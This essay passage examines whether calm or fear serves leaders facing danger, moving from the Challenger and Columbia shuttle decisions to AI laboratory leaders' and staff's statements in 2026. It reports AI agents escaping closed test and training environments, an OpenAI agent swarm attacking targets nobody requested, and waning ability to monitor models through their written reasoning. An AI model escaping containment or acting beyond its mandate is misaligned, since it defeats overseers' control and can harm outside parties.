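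George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation, but that he wouldn't launch against the company's advice. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour to confer privately. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they could see that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol approved the launch. Two of the four remembered their discussion as unemotional and rational.

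Lund explained afterwards that Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe. That night they found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. By that standard, even a 50% chance of disaster would have been no reason to stop the launch.

### Calm from routine and calm from practice

The Challenger managers were calm about the O-ring damage because they had come to believe it was acceptable. Nothing suggests that their calm came from meditation, and a person can have equanimity without believing that a damaged ring is safe. The disaster is therefore a warning about complacency, which can also affect anxious people once a danger becomes familiar.

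However, practised calm could make complacency harder to notice. Most people can sometimes tell they have got used to a danger because they remember losing sleep over it. A director whose alarm has always passed quickly has no such memory.

Equanimity might also have helped that night, though this is speculation. Mulloy reportedly complained that Thiokol's temperature limit could delay the launch until April, and Hardy was evidently upset, so the people who wanted to launch had strong feelings of their own. Someone with equanimity would presumably have disliked a delay as much as they did, but might have found it easier to accept.

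A disaster doesn't keep people afraid for long, either. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another seven people, after insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager still doubted that foam was the cause, and said, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan, who worked on the investigation, found that engineers had come to accept the foam strikes as normal, much as they had accepted the damaged O-rings.

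### Limits set in advance

An organisation that can't count on its leaders to feel alarmed can set limits before anyone is eager to launch. A rule against launching below 53°F, for example, applies whether the director is calm or frightened, but it works only if she obeys it when she badly wants to launch.

NASA's launch constraint failed this test because Mulloy, who had imposed it, could also waive it. His superiors in charge of the launch didn't know that it existed or that he kept waiving it. Five days before the launch, somebody marked the problem as closed in NASA's tracking system, which Mulloy later called an error. Thiokol had asked for the closure, although its engineers were still working on a solution. When the commission asked one of them why Thiokol had requested it, he said he had been asked to do it.

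Under a stronger rule, someone who has no launch date to meet would have to approve each waiver, which would also go to top management with the reasons for it. Waivers also have to be rare, because no director could be alarmed by one more when there are already thousands. Dulac and colleagues report that the shuttle had more than 3,000 at any time, for a little over 4,000 of its most critical components.

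Limits can also drift. Each time the rings came back with more damage, managers could compare it with the damage they had last accepted, and the increase looked small. If each review had also shown the original standard of no damage, they would have seen how far they had moved from it.

A limit covers only dangers somebody has thought of, which is a serious problem for new technology. A company could instead stop work whenever anything unexpected happens and start again only when somebody can explain it. That rule would have grounded the shuttle in 1981. But Vaughan notes that unexpected problems appeared on every mission, so a strict version might have grounded it permanently. NASA did halt flights for obviously dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct. It had more trouble with faults the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

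### People whose job is to object

NASA already had people whose job was to object. Before every flight, it held a four-stage review that was deliberately adversarial and open to everyone. Vaughan found that the reviewers endorsed the risk anyway, because they depended on the project's own engineers for information. NASA's safety office depended on the agency for money and couldn't run its own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but visited too rarely to find problems that the engineers didn't consider serious.

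After Challenger, the commission recommended a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and local safety staff still got their money from the activities they were supposed to check. Budget cuts later reduced their numbers. After Columbia, investigators asked for an independent engineering authority funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for costs or schedules.

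Objectors therefore need a budget that the project can't cut, the means to run their own tests and the power to stop a launch. A leader can still undermine them by appointing someone timid or by overruling them whenever it matters. Objectors can also undermine themselves by opposing every launch because that is their job, since a director then learns no more from their objections than from the chronic worrier's worry. They would be more useful if they sometimes said that they had looked hard for a reason to stop and hadn't found one.

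### Getting a warning to the top

Warnings often start with junior staff, who may fear for their jobs and whose supervisors may not want to hear bad news. In one case in the Canadian air force, supervisors failed to register or act on four hazard reports from one corporal, and tore up two of them. A reporting system needs to protect people like him from punishment and let them bypass their supervisors. The same issue arises for staff at AI companies who disagree with their leaders.

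Protection would not have been enough at NASA, where warnings mostly got lost without anyone hiding them. In 1978 and 1979, a branch chief at Marshall signed two memos objecting to the joint, and the commission found no reply to either. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, began a report in October 1985 with the word "HELP!" He came to believe that Thiokol shouldn't ship any more motors until the seals were fixed. When the commission asked if he had told anyone, he said, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

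Information was also lost as it moved up through management. In February 1985 Mulloy told the shuttle projects office in an 18-page briefing that cold made leaks past the rings more likely. By the time it reached the top-level review, the briefing had been cut to a one-page chart that listed the risk as acceptable and didn't mention the cold. The night before Challenger's launch, Mulloy's boss decided not to tell the next level of management about Thiokol's concerns.

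So a leader who wants warnings needs not only to promise that no one will be punished, but also to read some of the warnings in the engineers' own words and make sure that each gets an answer. A calm leader may be better at reading unpleasant reports, if the decoupling model of equanimity is right, but she still has to ask for them.

### Teams of mixed temperament

Ein-Dor's experiments with smoke suggest that anxious people notice danger sooner, so a calm leader could employ some. Weick and Sutcliffe advise managers to seek information from a variety of sources. But Thiokol had a mixture of temperaments on the night before the Challenger launch, and it made no difference because the worried engineers could only advise the managers.

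How much a mixed team helps depends on what its worried members can do. Take two colleagues from the earlier example, one who worries about 80% of dangerous projects and 40% of safe ones, and a very calm one who worries about 20% and 5%. Suppose they judge independently, and 50 of 1,000 projects are dangerous:

| Who can start an investigation | Dangerous projects investigated | Safe projects investigated |
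|---|---|---|
| The calm person alone | 10 of 50 | about 48 of 950 |
| Both, but only if they agree | 8 of 50 | 19 of 950 |
| Either of them | 42 of 50 | about 409 of 950 |

If the calm person is in charge and investigates only when she shares her colleague's worry, the team finds fewer dangerous projects than she would find alone. If either can start an investigation, they find more than four times as many. They also investigate about 409 safe projects, which is acceptable under the smoke-detector principle as long as investigating takes few resources.

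The leader therefore has to let worried employees order tests she thinks are unnecessary, and she has to fund those tests. She also has to keep these employees. If she finds them tiresome and gradually replaces them with people who share her temperament, the organisation will lose its ability to detect danger, even if nobody intends that.

### How a leader reacts to bad news

Leaders can discourage warnings without meaning to. Lund said that Hardy's remark about being "appalled" made him wonder what he had missed, and that he had never heard such things from Marshall before. The senior manager who told Lund to change hats said the remark made little difference to him, but thought it probably affected lower-level engineers more than managers. Both men had approved a fatal launch, so they had reason to stress or play down the pressure on them. Still, an angry reaction from an important customer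 could plausibly make people doubt their own judgment.

One point in favour of calm leaders is that an engineer will probably find it easier to report a cracked valve to someone who won't panic or shout. In a study of European air traffic organisations, Fruhen, Mearns and colleagues (2013) asked 76 people who reported directly to chief executives what helps a chief executive influence safety, and interviewed nine senior managers about their work. Social competence and knowledge of safety stood out in both groups. The study collected opinions and didn't compare safety records, but the opinions came from people who have to deliver bad news to the boss.

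Calm can discourage warnings too. If a director hears about the valve, smiles and moves on to the next item, the engineer may conclude that it isn't serious, or that the director doesn't care. Staff can't see whether her calm comes from equanimity or indifference, so they have to judge by what she does. She can write the problem down, name someone to investigate it and say what result would make her delay the launch. It also helps if she asks for objections before giving her own opinion, and asks for evidence that the launch is safe rather than evidence that it isn't.

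## What the leaders and staff of AI laboratories show

Staff can see how their director responds to a warning, but everyone else knows the leaders of AI laboratories mainly through essays, interviews and news reports. In 2026 several of these leaders wrote openly about how dangerous they think their work is, and one also advised people on how to think and talk about the danger.

### What the leaders say about fear

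In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks people to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He thinks some of the least sensible people were the loudest in 2023 and 2024, and that they called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He says this led to a backlash, and that by 2026 many politicians cared more about AI's opportunities than its risks, although the danger was closer than before.

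But in the same essay, Amodei says he hopes to "jolt people awake" and calls it absurd to think there is nothing to worry about. He also thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. This is close to the position that feelings should fit the facts, though he also worries that exaggerated alarm provokes a backlash.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei presents himself as the reasonable one between two extremes and attacks anyone who speaks too plainly. The objection has some merit, because the term "doomerism" conflates a forecast with a tone of voice. Someone could calmly put the chance of disaster at 90%, and calling them a doomer would give no reason to think the figure is wrong.

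Amodei does give reasons elsewhere in the essay. He thinks the argument that AI systems will inevitably seek power depends on hidden assumptions, and he says he has learned from more than a decade of work on such systems that neat theories about them often fail. That experience is valuable, but all of it comes from systems weaker than the ones he is worried about.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sounds more troubled. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in mid-2023, after early results with models that reason step by step. He and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetime. He now calls for "extreme caution" and is concerned that nobody is prepared for what is coming. One reason is that OpenAI looks for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning its models write out as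 they work, and he says the company can rely on this less and less.

Pachocki also writes that an all-out race "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". That sounds much like Carlsmith's distinction between believing in a danger and feeling it.

Sam Altman said in 2022 that he could bring a calmer temperament to AI. On 30 November 2026, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's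 control over its future. They also write, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A numerical limit has the advantage of staying the same whether the chief executive is calm or frightened. But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if one didn't.

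Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. In January 2026 he complained that respected people had done a lot of damage by telling stories about the end of the world. Huang may be calm by temperament, or he may just think the danger is small. Nvidia also sells more chips if AI companies keep growing. It's unclear from his remarks how much each of these affects his view.

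### How Amodei came to want a slowdown

By September 2026 Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He says this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's swarm attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

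Amodei points out that the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt, but he thinks every leading AI company should act as if it had happened to them. NASA's managers, by contrast, accepted the risk of damaged O-rings because earlier shuttle flights with the damage had returned safely.

He may still have changed his mind late. In January he had already written that AI might build its own successors within one or two years, and that this process would accelerate rapidly in the coming months. By Carlsmith's reasoning, someone who expects to be more worried in September should often already be more worried in January.

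Amodei has a fair answer to this. In January he also wrote that much stronger action might become necessary, but only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. He had said roughly what would change his mind, and he changed it when he thought that evidence had arrived. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

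Waiting for evidence works only if the evidence arrives before the catastrophe and leaves enough time to act. Amodei got a warning that did little damage, but he couldn't have counted on that in January.

None of this shows whether he became more frightened or felt much the same in both months and just revised his forecast.

### What the staff say

Jacob Coxon, who said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

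Some sceptics think AI companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and he had less reason to promote the company because he was leaving it. That supports his sincerity, but he could still have overestimated the danger.

The public also hears mostly from the most alarmed staff. If one in 200 employees at a company of 2,000 would be alarmed enough to resign even if the work were quite safe, ten people would resign. One resignation is therefore weak evidence of danger by itself, and what the person saw matters more than how frightened they were. The escapes from test environments that OpenAI and Anthropic reported that summer are better evidence, because anyone can assess them without knowing how Coxon felt.

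Coxon and his former chief executive, Amodei, both thought AI might soon be very dangerous and that competition was increasing the danger. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already" (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *AI: OpenAI’s ‘Alien Mind’ Essay*). Less than a week after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his own warning about the next 6 to 12 months. Despite their similar views, Coxon left the industry while Amodei kept running one of its leading companies.

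Amodei and Coxon seem to disagree about what helps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can reduce the overall risk by setting an example that its rivals then have to match. For instance, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices made them choose Anthropic. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Coxon evidently thinks the race matters more than the example. Activists and survivalists in the 1980s disagreed in a similar way about nuclear war.

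Staff at OpenAI also responded publicly to Pachocki's essay, and Mowshowitz collected some of their reactions in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026). Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for recursive self-improvement, welcomed voluntary slowdowns but doubted that every company would slow down when it needed to. Another employee joined Twitter just to raise the alarm, after promising himself he never would.

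A third employee said this attitude had been common at OpenAI for as long as they had worked there, but that the company hadn't shown it enough in public. If that is right, people outside the company could have mistaken a change in what OpenAI said for a change in how its staff felt.

Silence can be just as misleading. Mowshowitz also quotes someone outside the laboratories who was still extremely worried about AI but had mostly stopped talking about it, partly for their health and partly to avoid causing unnecessary panic. Anyone judging by their posts would have thought they had calmed down.

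### Calm that follows a forecast

Some researchers have become less worried because they changed their minds about the facts. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough to keep AI under human control. Coxon, by contrast, resigned because he thought the danger from AI wasn't under control.

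David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Going from the middle of the first range to the middle of the second requires quite strong evidence. The odds of extinction fall from about 0.82 (45 to 55) to about 0.07 (6.5 to 93.5), so by Bayes' rule, what he learned must have been about twelve times as likely in a world where humanity survives as in one where AI wipes it out.

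A colleague could ask Dalrymple what that evidence was and decide whether it is that strong. That would be more useful than asking whether he had become too relaxed. According to the article, researchers have made progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want, but some of its biggest problems are far from solved.

Surveys have a similar limit, because they usually record researchers' estimates rather than their emotions. In 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents also rated how much concern various dangers deserved, but a researcher can think a danger deserves extreme concern without feeling anxious about it. The figures are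 also dated, because AI systems have become far more capable since 2023.

### Which words have cost something

Publishing a worried essay is easier than acting on it. Mowshowitz thinks Pachocki's essay is probably the best piece about the overall situation from inside a major laboratory, but says OpenAI still needs to act as if it has absorbed what Pachocki wrote.

OpenAI's record is mixed. On 8 September, two days after the date on Pachocki's essay, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* the company's statement that its AI agents now do three days' work for every day's work by its human researchers. Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He mentions that the company could make its models better at mathematics research but gives this a lower priority.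 OpenAI therefore has some choice about which abilities to develop, and it is choosing the one that worries Pachocki, partly in the hope that automated researchers will help solve the safety problem.

But OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

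An action that sets a company back should count as stronger evidence of concern than an essay. Suppose an outsider sees a 50% chance that a company takes the danger seriously and a 50% chance that it only wants to look responsible. If 90% of serious companies and 70% of the others would publish a worried essay, the essay raises the chance that the company is serious from 50% to 56% (0.9/1.6). If 80% of serious companies and 20% of the others would pause after an escape, a pause raises it from 50% to 80%. These figures are made up, and the pause would be weaker evidence if it were short or if lawyers had insisted on it.

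Anthropic committed in September to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and by November it had begun working with them. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he expects great benefits from it.

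He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. As stated, that promise depends on the judgment of people who have strong reasons to continue, much as NASA's launch constraint depended on a manager who could waive it. The laws he proposes, which include outside audits and limits on the speed of AI self-improvement, would leave less to his judgment.

Amodei's financial interests make his motives hard to judge. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, which could protect its lead. Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind, responded favourably to the proposal, but they might have seen a slowdown as a chance to catch up. Since self-interest could explain support from all three, looking at who benefits doesn't help much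 in deciding who is sincere. Karpf's stronger point is that even a sincere chief executive shouldn't set the pace of AI development.

### Why worried leaders keep building

Amodei and Pachocki both say that AI could soon be extremely dangerous, and both still help build it. So alarm, or at least the belief that alarm is justified, hasn't been enough to stop the race. Competition could explain this even if both are sincere.

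Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both slow down, 5% if only one does and 8% if both race. A catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000 for everyone. If one company races while the other slows down, 50 worth of business moves from the slower one to the faster one. The average results for the first company are:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
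| Company slows down | −20 | −100 |
| Company races | 0 | −80 |

The company is better off by 20 if it races, whatever its rival does, so even a calm leader who judged all the probabilities correctly would race. But if both companies race, each ends up with −80, instead of the −20 each would get if both slowed down.

Fear could change that decision. If a leader gives a catastrophe twice as much weight, slowing down when her rival doesn't is worth 60 to her, because it reduces the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points. She would lose only 50 in business, so she slows down. Fear, or a strong aversion to losses, would then be an advantage even if it didn't improve her estimate of the danger.

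How much fear it would take to make her stop depends on what she thinks her own restraint would achieve. If she believes that her rivals would cause nearly the same danger without her, so that slowing down on her own would reduce the chance of catastrophe by only half a percentage point, she would stop only if she gave the catastrophe more than ten times its normal weight. Pachocki and Amodei both seem to doubt that one company can do enough by itself. Pachocki says that OpenAI will hold back on its own if necessary, but that the problem needs broader measures.

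An agreement would make it much easier to slow down. If both companies could commit to the same pace and check each other, they would be choosing between −20 and −80, and neither would need fear to choose correctly. Altman and Brockman's shared limits are meant to do this, and they say the limits would keep cautious companies from being left behind. The missing details about who would check are important because the agreement depends on those checks.

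The most frightened people may never have joined an AI company, which is another reason to be careful about concluding that fear doesn't stop people. Amodei says that before Anthropic existed he faced a "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", and other people presumably decided not to.

Suppose 1,000 people could run an AI project, half of them frightened and half calm. If 80% of the frightened people and 20% of the calm ones decide against it, 100 frightened people and 400 calm ones go ahead. Fear would have kept out 300 people who would otherwise have joined. But someone who looked only at the people running projects would see 100 frightened people building anyway, and might conclude that fear makes no difference.

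But those 300 people wouldn't necessarily have made anyone safer by staying out. Calm people would then run 80% of the projects and, with enough money and talent, might build just as fast. Similarly, when a worried researcher resigns from a company, the remaining staff are less worried on average. Resigning may still be worth it if it alerts the public or persuades a government to act, as Coxon presumably hopes.

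We also can't see what the same leaders would have done in a different mood. OpenAI might not have paused in September if its chief scientist had been more relaxed, and a more frightened one might have led it to pause for longer, or to race harder for fear of a rival. We can't find out by comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, because the two companies also differ in their products, investors and recent accidents, and their leaders have seen different internal results.

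It would be more informative to compare people in the same laboratory who have seen the same results. Before each major test, the laboratory could ask its senior staff how worried they feel, how likely they think the model is to cheat or escape, and whether they would go ahead. It could keep the answers private until after the test, so that nobody had a reason to sound braver or more concerned than they were. After enough tests, the laboratory would know whose worry had predicted trouble, and whether calmer people had approved tests they should have stopped.
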